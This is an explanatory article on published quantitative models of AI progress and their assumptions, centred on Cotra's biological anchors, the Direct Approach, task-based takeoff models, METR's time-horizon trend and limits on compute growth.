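# Published models of AI progress: what they assume and where they disagree

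## What is a model of AI progress, and which ones have been published?

A model of AI progress is a calculation that uses assumptions about the causes of progress to forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, or how fast it will improve after that. The causes are usually computing power, better algorithms and the work of researchers. In an early attempt in 1988, Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations per second that the human brain performs and predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts this history as background to the group's own model, which has 33 parameters.

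A model of AI progress differs from an opinion because its author states the inputs and the rule that links them, so anyone can change an input and see how the output changes. A small example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Thomas Kwa wrote in about 15 hours for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its eight parameters include the share of AI research and development that AI had already automated in January 2026, which Kwa put between 25% and 50%, and a difficulty parameter for how quickly further software improvements become harder to find. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. A reader who thinks Kwa is too optimistic about software can see how much that disagreement matters by setting the difficulty parameter to 0.9, near the top of his range of 0.3 to 1, which moves the median to 2034.

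In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, attributes some of the gap to economic deployment, which full automation requires but the ability to outperform humans does not. That may be right, but the respondents did not explain how they reached their dates, so nobody can check how much of the 69-year gap deployment explains.

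Models of AI progress still rely on opinion, which enters through their inputs. Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its own. Its forecasters also adjust the model's results. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. It is therefore worth checking whether a published date is a model's output or a forecaster's adjusted estimate.

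### Brundage's case for models

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, called for models of this kind in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), five years before Cotra's report, the first of the main ones in the table below. He observed that people who argued about technological unemployment, or about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, each relied on some theory of how AI advances, but seldom specified it well enough for anyone to test its assumptions or extrapolate from it. Surveys did not solve this problem, because their answers varied widely and their questions were usually about a single threshold, "human-level AI", although computers already far exceeded people at some things and were worse at others. Someone who wants to know which jobs AI will affect needs forecasts of abilities both below and above human level.

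Brundage had some evidence that models would do better. Earlier studies had found that quantitative technology forecasts generally beat qualitative ones, and that predictions about AI from explicit models generally beat those from intuition. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in 2026 Sarma and colleagues found no stock of resolved forecasts about general AI on which to judge anyone's accuracy. Brundage also thought that a model showing a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate could help policymakers, even if it gave no dates.

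Brundage described what a numerical model of AI progress should contain but did not build one. He said it should treat hardware as a separate input, include some measure of human research effort, and represent the links between sub-fields such as vision and language, since two impressive systems do not automatically combine into one. He also noticed that faster hardware both raises the performance of existing algorithms and lets researchers run more experiments, which leads to better algorithms. Later modellers included the second effect as *experimental compute*, the computing power that a laboratory uses for research runs rather than for the final training of a released system. They mostly dropped the sub-fields and represented AI ability as a single quantity.

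### Effective compute, milestones and elasticity

That quantity is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a system. *Algorithmic efficiency* is higher when it takes less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

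Suppose a developer's training compute grows by a factor of 4 in one year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Training the developer's new system with last year's methods would have taken 12 times last year's training compute.

This becomes a complete if crude model once it includes a *milestone*, the event whose date the model forecasts. Suppose the milestone is the full automation of coding, and it requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 12 times a year, the milestone arrives in about two years and nine months. If algorithmic efficiency only doubles each year, effective compute grows 8 times a year and the wait is three years and four months. These numbers are only illustrative, but in real models too, an error about the requirement matters less when effective compute grows faster.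 If the true requirement is ten times higher than the modeller thought, the milestone arrives eleven months later with growth of 12 times a year, but more than three years later with growth of 2 times a year.

Models that include researchers also need the concept of *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If research output has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to staff, 1% more staff yields about 0.3% more output, and twice the staff yields only about 23% more (2 to the power 0.3 is about 1.23). A modeller who expects millions of AI researchers to join the human ones has to choose such an elasticity, because it determines how much the AI researchers add to output when computing power for experiments does not grow with their numbers.

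### Four families of models

In the oldest approach, the modeller estimates how much effective compute a sufficiently capable system needs, then projects when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, based its estimates of the requirement on the human brain, the computation in a human lifetime and evolution. She assigned 10% of her weight to the possibility that all of the anchors are far too low, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, derives an upper limit on the requirement from scaling laws rather than biology. Scaling laws describe how a system's performance improves with more compute and data.

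Other modellers skip the requirement and extend a measured trend. The simplest case uses revenue. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1 times annually, and calculated that this would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project calls the exercise a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. A better-known trend is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Such extrapolations can also include causes. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so a slowdown in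 computing power slows the trend. For simplicity, the model leaves out research labour, so AI researchers cannot speed up progress in it.

Models in the third family divide work into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 and GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, both divide research and development this way. Each automated task frees effort for the rest, which speeds up the automation of the next one. Both models still need a compute requirement for full automation, which they base on the same kind of reasoning as Cotra's. Kwa's eight-parameter model also belongs to this family, but it includes only the tasks of AI research.

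The last family of models concentrates on a research feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Such a loop does not necessarily lead to explosive progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, which in principle helped engineers develop better photocopiers but led to no explosion in photocopying technology. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement yields enough to power the next. The same work estimates a roughly even chance that an AI-driven software loop would produce accelerating progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, looks for the condition under which the acceleration sustains itself.

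Many models belong to more than one of these families. Davidson's model has a requirement, tasks and a feedback loop, and the AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend before its feedback loop takes over. The table lists each model under its most distinctive component. The AI Futures Project is the source of the headline dates for Cotra, Davidson, GATE and its own two models. Sarma and colleagues are the source of Cotra's revision and the dates for the Direct Approach and the time-horizon trend. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means systems that match people at most economically valuable work.

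| Model | Author | Year | Family | Milestone | Headline forecast | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Requirement and supply | Transformative AI | Median 2050; 2040 in her 2022 revision | Training compute needed, judged from biology |
| Direct Approach | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | 2023 | Requirement and supply | Transformative AI | Median about 2033 | Upper limit on the training compute needed, from scaling laws |
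| Full Takeoff Model | Tom Davidson | 2023 | Task by task | AGI | 2040; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data | Gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of tasks |
| GATE | Ege Erdil and colleagues | 2025 | Task by task | AGI | 2034 | Training compute needed to automate all tasks |
| Time-horizon trend | Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues | 2025 | Measured trend | AI completes week-long projects | Late 2020s; late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend lasts | The time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate |
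| AI 2027 timelines model | Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and FutureSearch | 2025 | Measured trend, with feedback | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 | How much AI speeds up research before it automates all coding |
| Software feedback loop | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | Research feedback loop | Accelerating progress without more hardware | Roughly even chance, no date | Doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency |
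| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project | 2025 | Research feedback loop, after a measured trend | Automated coder (AI replaces a project's whole coding staff) | 2032 | Whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially; after the milestone, how fast research taste improves |
| Simpler timelines model | Thomas Kwa, METR | 2026 | Task by task | 99% automation of AI research and development | 2032 | How fast software gains get harder, and how readily they turn into automation |
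| Recursive self-improvement model | Cunningham and colleagues | 2026 | Research feedback loop | Self-sustaining algorithmic progress | A condition for self-sustaining acceleration | Return to researcher quality |

Two entries in the last column are based on work by outsiders. Kwa found that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could by itself move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. *TasteVal* (2026), a study that measures how well AI systems judge experiments compared with human experts, finds that once AI automates all coding, the speed of progress in the AI Futures Model depends heavily on *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. When the same study adds improving taste to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains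 itself over a wide range of returns to researcher quality, provided that no research spending goes to humans.

The dates in the table fall between late 2026 and 2034, except Cotra's two (2050 and 2040) and Davidson's original one (2040). The milestones differ and the models borrow from each other, so the similar dates don't amount to ten separate confirmations. For example, Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, which uses the time-horizon trend that he and his colleagues had measured.

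### Two earlier reviews

Two reviews had already gathered such forecasts. Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla compiled the first for Epoch AI in January 2023. They separated explicit models from judgment-based forecasts, such as surveys and prediction platforms. They then divided the models into "inside view" models, which use details like compute and algorithms, and "outside view" models, which rely on broad base rates. Staff members estimated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and the review normalises and averages these estimates.

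The review's highlights give medians from 2043 to after 2100, but the medians in its full table range from 2039 to after the year 3000. The earliest is from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the latest is from a model that counts the insights AI still needs and assumes that they arrive at a steady pace. Among the explicit models, the staff gave half of the total weight to Cotra's, which has a median of 2052 in this review. The weighted average of the explicit models had a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the judgment-based forecasts.

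The average of 2089 deserves little trust, and Epoch AI warns against relying on it. It depends on whose weights are used. One respondent gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83, while another gave it 0.42 and put more on an outside-view model. The forecasts also used different milestones, and the reviewers had to interpolate many of the figures. The review's age is now a larger problem, because none of its five explicit models, as it describes them, includes AI that speeds up AI research, and METR's time-horizon series did not yet exist. The review is a good record of the field just before three of the four families of models took their present form.

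RAND's 2026 review covers more ground in less numerical detail. Sarma and colleagues discuss surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but do not endorse any date. They say their review is not systematic, because most of this literature appears on blogs, forums and organisations' websites rather than in indexed journals. They chose the main works from their own knowledge of the field. Between October and December 2025, language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors reviewed the drafts and corrected them. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and each co-author then checked every citation.

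Sarma and colleagues mainly find that estimates have moved earlier under every method. The median in the survey of researchers fell from 2060 to 2047 in one year, and the Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They take the shift more seriously because they see the methods as independent, but the methods are not fully independent. Epoch AI had already noted that judgment-based forecasts may use the published models as inputs, and everyone involved has seen the same AI systems appear. The shift is real, but it provides fewer separate pieces of evidence than there are methods.

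The two reviews also contradict each other about what one model predicts. Both describe Davidson's 2021 "semi-informative priors", an outside-view model that treats past AI research as a series of failed trials and infers the chance that the next one will succeed. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the middle of this century under its base assumptions, and as early as the 2030s under others. Epoch AI reports a median after 2100. Epoch AI's version is easier to check because it includes probabilities of 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which rule out a mid-century median.

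## How much computation would human-level AI need?

Nobody can measure the training compute of human-level AI until it is built, so modellers have to estimate it indirectly. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the brain and its history to estimate how many FLOP a developer would need to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms and two to five years of design work. Cotra's model accounts for later improvements in algorithms separately, by steadily reducing that number.

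### The brain as a starting point

The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If one signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith's earlier study for Open Philanthropy put the figure between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 commentary on Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central value and multiplied it by ten because she judged the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. On her estimate, a transformative system would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for every second of human-speed thinking.

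That is only the cost of running the system. Training costs far more, because the system first has to work through an enormous number of examples. Cotra's formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per second of thinking, 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra put P at about 3 × 10¹⁴ by assuming a ratio of computation to parameters like that of existing networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra fitted K and α to existing systems, and with α near 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H is the *effective horizon*, the number of seconds of experience the system goes through before it gets feedback on its performance.

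Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that could learn to run a company only by running companies might have to run one for years before getting feedback. In Astral Codex Ten's rounded version, training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, so a one-year horizon takes about 30 million times as much computation as a one-second horizon.

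Cotra thought short horizons would be enough for a fair amount of paid work. A customer-service system could learn most of its job one sentence at a time, and code-completion tools were already a little useful in July 2020. But she suspected that transformative AI would also have to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly. Natural selection improved that ability over generations lasting years, and training it directly might need equally slow feedback. She gave most weight to horizons of hours or days because she thought developers would find ways to split up long tasks or reward progress along the way.

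### Six anchors and a remainder

Cotra also used three anchors that do not start from a brain-sized network of the usual design. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds from birth to about age 32 to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the median by a factor of 1,000, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes of reading.

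The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm (about 10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the genome anchor, she kept the brain's speed but set the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, reasoning that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than whole brains.

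| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (hours to days) | about 3 × 10³⁴ at eight hours | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (months to years) | about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
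| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because companies could already afford training runs near that size, and she would have expected one of them to have built something transformative if that much computation were enough. She applied the same reasoning to every anchor, ruling out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and lowering the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but barely changed the others. She also objected to the genome anchor on empirical grounds. It implied that about $2.25 million should have been enough to train a network that learns new games as well as a mouse-sized brain might, and nobody had managed it.

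The weights are judgements. When Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines*, she told readers that its numbers were "very much in flux". In his 2020 review, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman objected mainly to her giving weight to all of the anchors. A weighted mixture keeps the full width of every anchor, so it suits someone who thinks that one of them is right but does not know which. Someone who regarded the anchors as separate noisy measurements of the same quantity would multiply the distributions instead and get a narrower answer. Cotra's mixture is very wide but nearly balanced, with 35% of the weight on the three anchors with the lowest compute estimates, and 35% on the two with the highest and the remainder combined. Its centre therefore falls close to the medium-horizon anchor.

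### From FLOP to a date

If the horizon is eight hours, or about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, at 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, or about 15,000 times the annual output of the United States.

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years (2.5 in the table below). She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, capped at 1% of gross domestic product, which would grow by 3% a year.

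| Year | Training compute required (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300,000 trillion | about $1 million |
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $19,000 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $73 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $0.29 trillion | about $0.4 trillion |

The budget reaches its ceiling in about 2042, and the run becomes affordable in 2044. Cotra's full model repeats this calculation across her whole distribution of requirements. Astral Codex Ten reports that it gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her median as 2090 under conservative settings and 2040 under aggressive ones, compared with a best guess of 2050.

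In the worked example, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only about four years. The date depends more on the yearly rates. If algorithms halved the requirement every year instead of every 2.5 years, the run would become affordable in about 2036.

Alexander tried the model and got the impression that changing its assumptions had little effect on its forecast. He changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of output, lowered economic growth to 2%, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But he made these changes all at once, and the faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier while the smaller budgets and more expensive hardware made it later. Varying one rate at a time would have shown him how much each affects the forecast.

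### A limit from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach (2023) starts from scaling laws, which describe how fast a language model's prediction error falls toward a minimum as training compute grows. The model predicts by assigning a probability to every possible next word. No model could get below the minimum error, because human writing is not fully predictable.

The same excess, here called d, determines how hard it is to tell the model's writing from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text by a human. Each word moves the judge's log odds towards "human" by d on average. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of R to 1 therefore has to read about this many words:

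n = ln(R) / d

For odds of 9 to 1, ln(R) is about 2.2. If d is 0.01, the judge needs about 220 words. If d is 0.0001, the judge needs about 22,000 words, more than most scientific papers contain.

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model can do the work of writing a scientific paper if even an ideal judge cannot distinguish its papers from a scientist's. The training compute needed to reach that point is therefore sufficient for the task. It may not be necessary, because a model could write excellent papers in a style that everyone recognises as a machine's, so the calculation gives an upper limit. They also adjust for human judges, who need more text than an ideal judge to tell the difference, and this lowers the compute requirement.

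The limit depends on extending a scaling law far beyond the systems on which researchers measured it. Suppose d is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15. Making the judge read ten times as much then takes nearly five million times the compute. With an exponent of −0.2, it takes 100,000 times the compute, so a small error in the exponent causes a very large error in the estimated FLOP.

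Producing convincing text is also different from doing the work it describes. An average over words gives little weight to a single false step that ruins a proof, and writing a convincing account of an experiment is not the same as running it. However, developers no longer rely on text prediction alone. They also train models by rewarding successful answers and give them more inference compute to reason with. Both methods can raise ability without reducing d, so the upper limit still holds but is less informative about when human-level AI will arrive.

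### A forecast without a requirement

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors of 2021 avoid the question of FLOP requirements altogether. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures and no success, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). Before the first attempt that probability is one half, an absurd value for the first year of AI research. Davidson generalised the rule so that the modeller chooses the first-trial probability, f:

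probability that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (n + 1/f)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then m / (n + m + 1/f − 1). If each calendar year from 1956, when the field began, counts as one trial, there had been 64 failures by the start of 2020 (n = 64), and 16 more trials remained before 2036 (m = 16).

| First-trial probability | Chance of success before 2036 |
|---|---|
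| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |

When f, the starting guess for the yearly probability, is below about 1/100, the model's result is nearly proportional to it. If f is 1/300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly probability only to 1/364, because the record is too short to change the estimate much. The modeller has to justify f by comparing AI with suitable reference classes, and people can reasonably choose different ones.

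The estimated probability also depends on how a trial is defined. A modeller can count units of research input, such as researcher-years, instead of calendar years. In a growing field, counting research input puts more trials into the near future and raises the probability. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which Epoch AI says draws on three such definitions.

This method is useful against someone who is certain that AI is imminent merely because it feels imminent. But the forecast changes only according to whether AGI has arrived, so a year in which AI systems learned to complete a day's programming would lower it as much as a year in which nothing happened. Its low probabilities deserved more attention in 2021, when there was less direct evidence about how capable large networks could become.

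### Does the brain constrain the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thought Cotra's method was unsound from the start. His dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with Hans Moravec's failed forecast of human-level AI in 2010. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹³ operations per second, in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

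Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first but knew almost nothing about the other two. Cotra could answer that Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a brain-sized system, while she also included training. Yudkowsky thought this did not fix the method, because she still had no evidence that AI and brains use computation in comparable ways. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

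He also gave a reason human-level AI might need less computation than the brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A chip can run a long series of steps one after another, and some tasks take far less computation that way.

Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought this misrepresents how algorithms improve. He argued that if her rate had held in the past, a researcher with the methods of 2006 should have been able to reproduce the deep learning of 2021 by using about 50 times as much compute, which he found absurd.

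A chess comparison by Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, partly supports each side. According to Astral Codex Ten, modern software would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by well over a factor of 1,000. By that measure hardware contributed more, as Cotra's emphasis on compute would suggest. But the old software could not match 2015 playing strength with any practical amount of compute, so the new algorithms look indispensable at that level. The measured gain from algorithms therefore depends on the level of performance, whereas Cotra's model uses a single rate of algorithmic progress.

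Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the exercise, which was to put a rough upper limit on the date of transformative AI. He argued that by the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. An unforeseen paradigm would bring the date forward, which is compatible with an upper limit. Karnofsky said he would take energy use, such as the brain's 20 watts, seriously as an anchor if AI had improved steadily with its use of power, as it had with its use of computation.

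The upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, guessing that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Systems descended from GPT-3 have since gone well past it, which favours Karnofsky's view, but they are not a clean test because they also use reward-based training and longer reasoning.

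However, his defence supports only the claim that AI should arrive by about 2050 at the latest, which doesn't make 2050 the most likely date. Cotra considered reading her dates as upper limits, but she also found reasons to read them as lower limits and settled on treating them as central estimates.

### Why the forecast came out late

Cotra was the first to revise her forecast, and in 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. According to Epoch AI, she did so partly because she had set a lower threshold for what would count as transformative and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would reach it.

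In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander blamed the report's error mainly on its estimate of algorithmic progress. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but in Epoch's data it tripled each year. Training compute also grew somewhat faster than she expected, by a factor of 3.6 a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had forecast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

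In the worked example, the requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is about 3 × 10¹¹ times the roughly 10²³ FLOP used in the biggest training runs of 2020. Training runs would reach it in about 21 years if their compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, or in about 11 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7. The faster rate moves the anchor's date from 2041 to 2031 with the same biological assumptions. Crox got a similar result when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's takeoff model, which then gave 2030.

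Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a single study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the oldest one halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for transformative AI.

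Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error in this parameter. A halving time of 16 months corresponds to growth of only about 1.7 times a year, so the unadjusted figure would also have been far too low. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task with few gains left to find, whereas efficiency improves faster at the frontier. (How much faster, and how well anyone can measure it, are still in dispute.)

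At least one critic saw the problem before the data confirmed it. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn re-ran Cotra's model in 2022 with his own inputs and judged 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten credits him with expecting faster algorithmic gains and with noticing that Cotra had entered the rates for algorithms and hardware prices as single values rather than distributions. Nearly all of her stated uncertainty was about how much computation transformative AI would require, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical.

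Alexander concludes that the report would have looked prescient if one number had been corrected. There are several reasons to doubt this. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with other forecasts, but no event has yet confirmed any of them. Alexander also thinks that the choice of anchors mattered little because the extreme ones cancel out. He rules out short horizons because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, yet are not transformative. Here he confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before feedback in training, with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished system can complete. A system that learned mostly from next-word prediction may still manage long tasks, so the short-horizon anchor remains possible.

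Yudkowsky's supporters point out that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and that events have so far moved in his direction. They also regard the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which use extra inference compute to work through a problem, as the kind of change that a forecast based on training compute was bound to miss. Alexander considers that change real but too small to explain much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The available evidence favors Alexander here, since the measured growth in effective compute is enough on its own to bring the forecast date forward by a decade. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to bring AI sooner has not clearly arrived.

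A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised the most awkward objection, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra meant to estimate the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, but she judged how far AI lagged behind the brain from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If the estimate isn't tied to a particular year, nobody knows which year to start subtracting algorithmic gains from. The correction that rescues the forecast also makes this flaw much more serious, because a 20-year error in the starting point changes the requirement by a factor of about 190 at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and more than three billion at the corrected rate.

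## How long can computing power keep growing?

In a model like Cotra's, the forecast date depends on how quickly developers can supply training compute as well as on how much they need. The supply is a product of four factors:

training compute = money spent on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × share of the chips given to one run × length of the run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI capacity. Each H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A tenth of those chips, running for 100 days at 30% of peak speed, would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate in mid-2026. OpenAI could do a training run ten times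 larger by using half of its chips for 200 days, but it could make that increase only once, and further growth would have to come from more money or better chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, faster than the factor of 3.6 in Crox's report card. The cost of a training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and a dollar spent on chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which roughly agrees with Epoch's figure for compute growth.

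The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gets a similar answer by counting chips. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 in 2026, each about eight times as fast as GPT-4's. That works out to 2.1 times as many chips each year, each 1.7 times as fast. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the three rates again gives fivefold annual growth in training compute.

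### What the models assume

Cotra fixed her spending schedule in advance. In *GATE* (2025), a hypothetical planner chooses how much of the economy's output to invest in chips, research and other capital to maximize the long-run value of consumption. As AI automates more work, output rises and the planner has more to invest. An optional setting adds uncertainty about what more compute will achieve, which reduces investment.

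| Model | Spending | FLOP per dollar | When growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | $1 billion for the largest run in 2025, then doubling every two years | Grows 1.32 times a year | When one run costs 1% of US output, about 2042 |
| *GATE* | Chosen by the planner, with extra costs for building quickly | Rises with hardware research, up to a limit | When more investment no longer pays for the consumption it displaces |
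| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | OpenAI's own projection to 2030, then the growth rate of 2029–2030 | Keeps its 2018–2025 growth rate | About 2028 |

Cotra's two rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of only about 1.9 a year after 2025. The basic model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* holds training compute fixed, while a richer version lets higher economic output pay for more of it. A plain extrapolation of METR's time-horizon trend doesn't include compute, so it implicitly assumes that whatever growth in compute drove the trend will continue.

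### Evidence up to late 2026

Nobody outside the companies knows whether training compute is still growing fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, and no developer or research institute has published an estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the power and chips an AI company probably had in late 2025. That is only twice Grok 4's total and below the trend, but the guess is too rough to show that growth has slowed.

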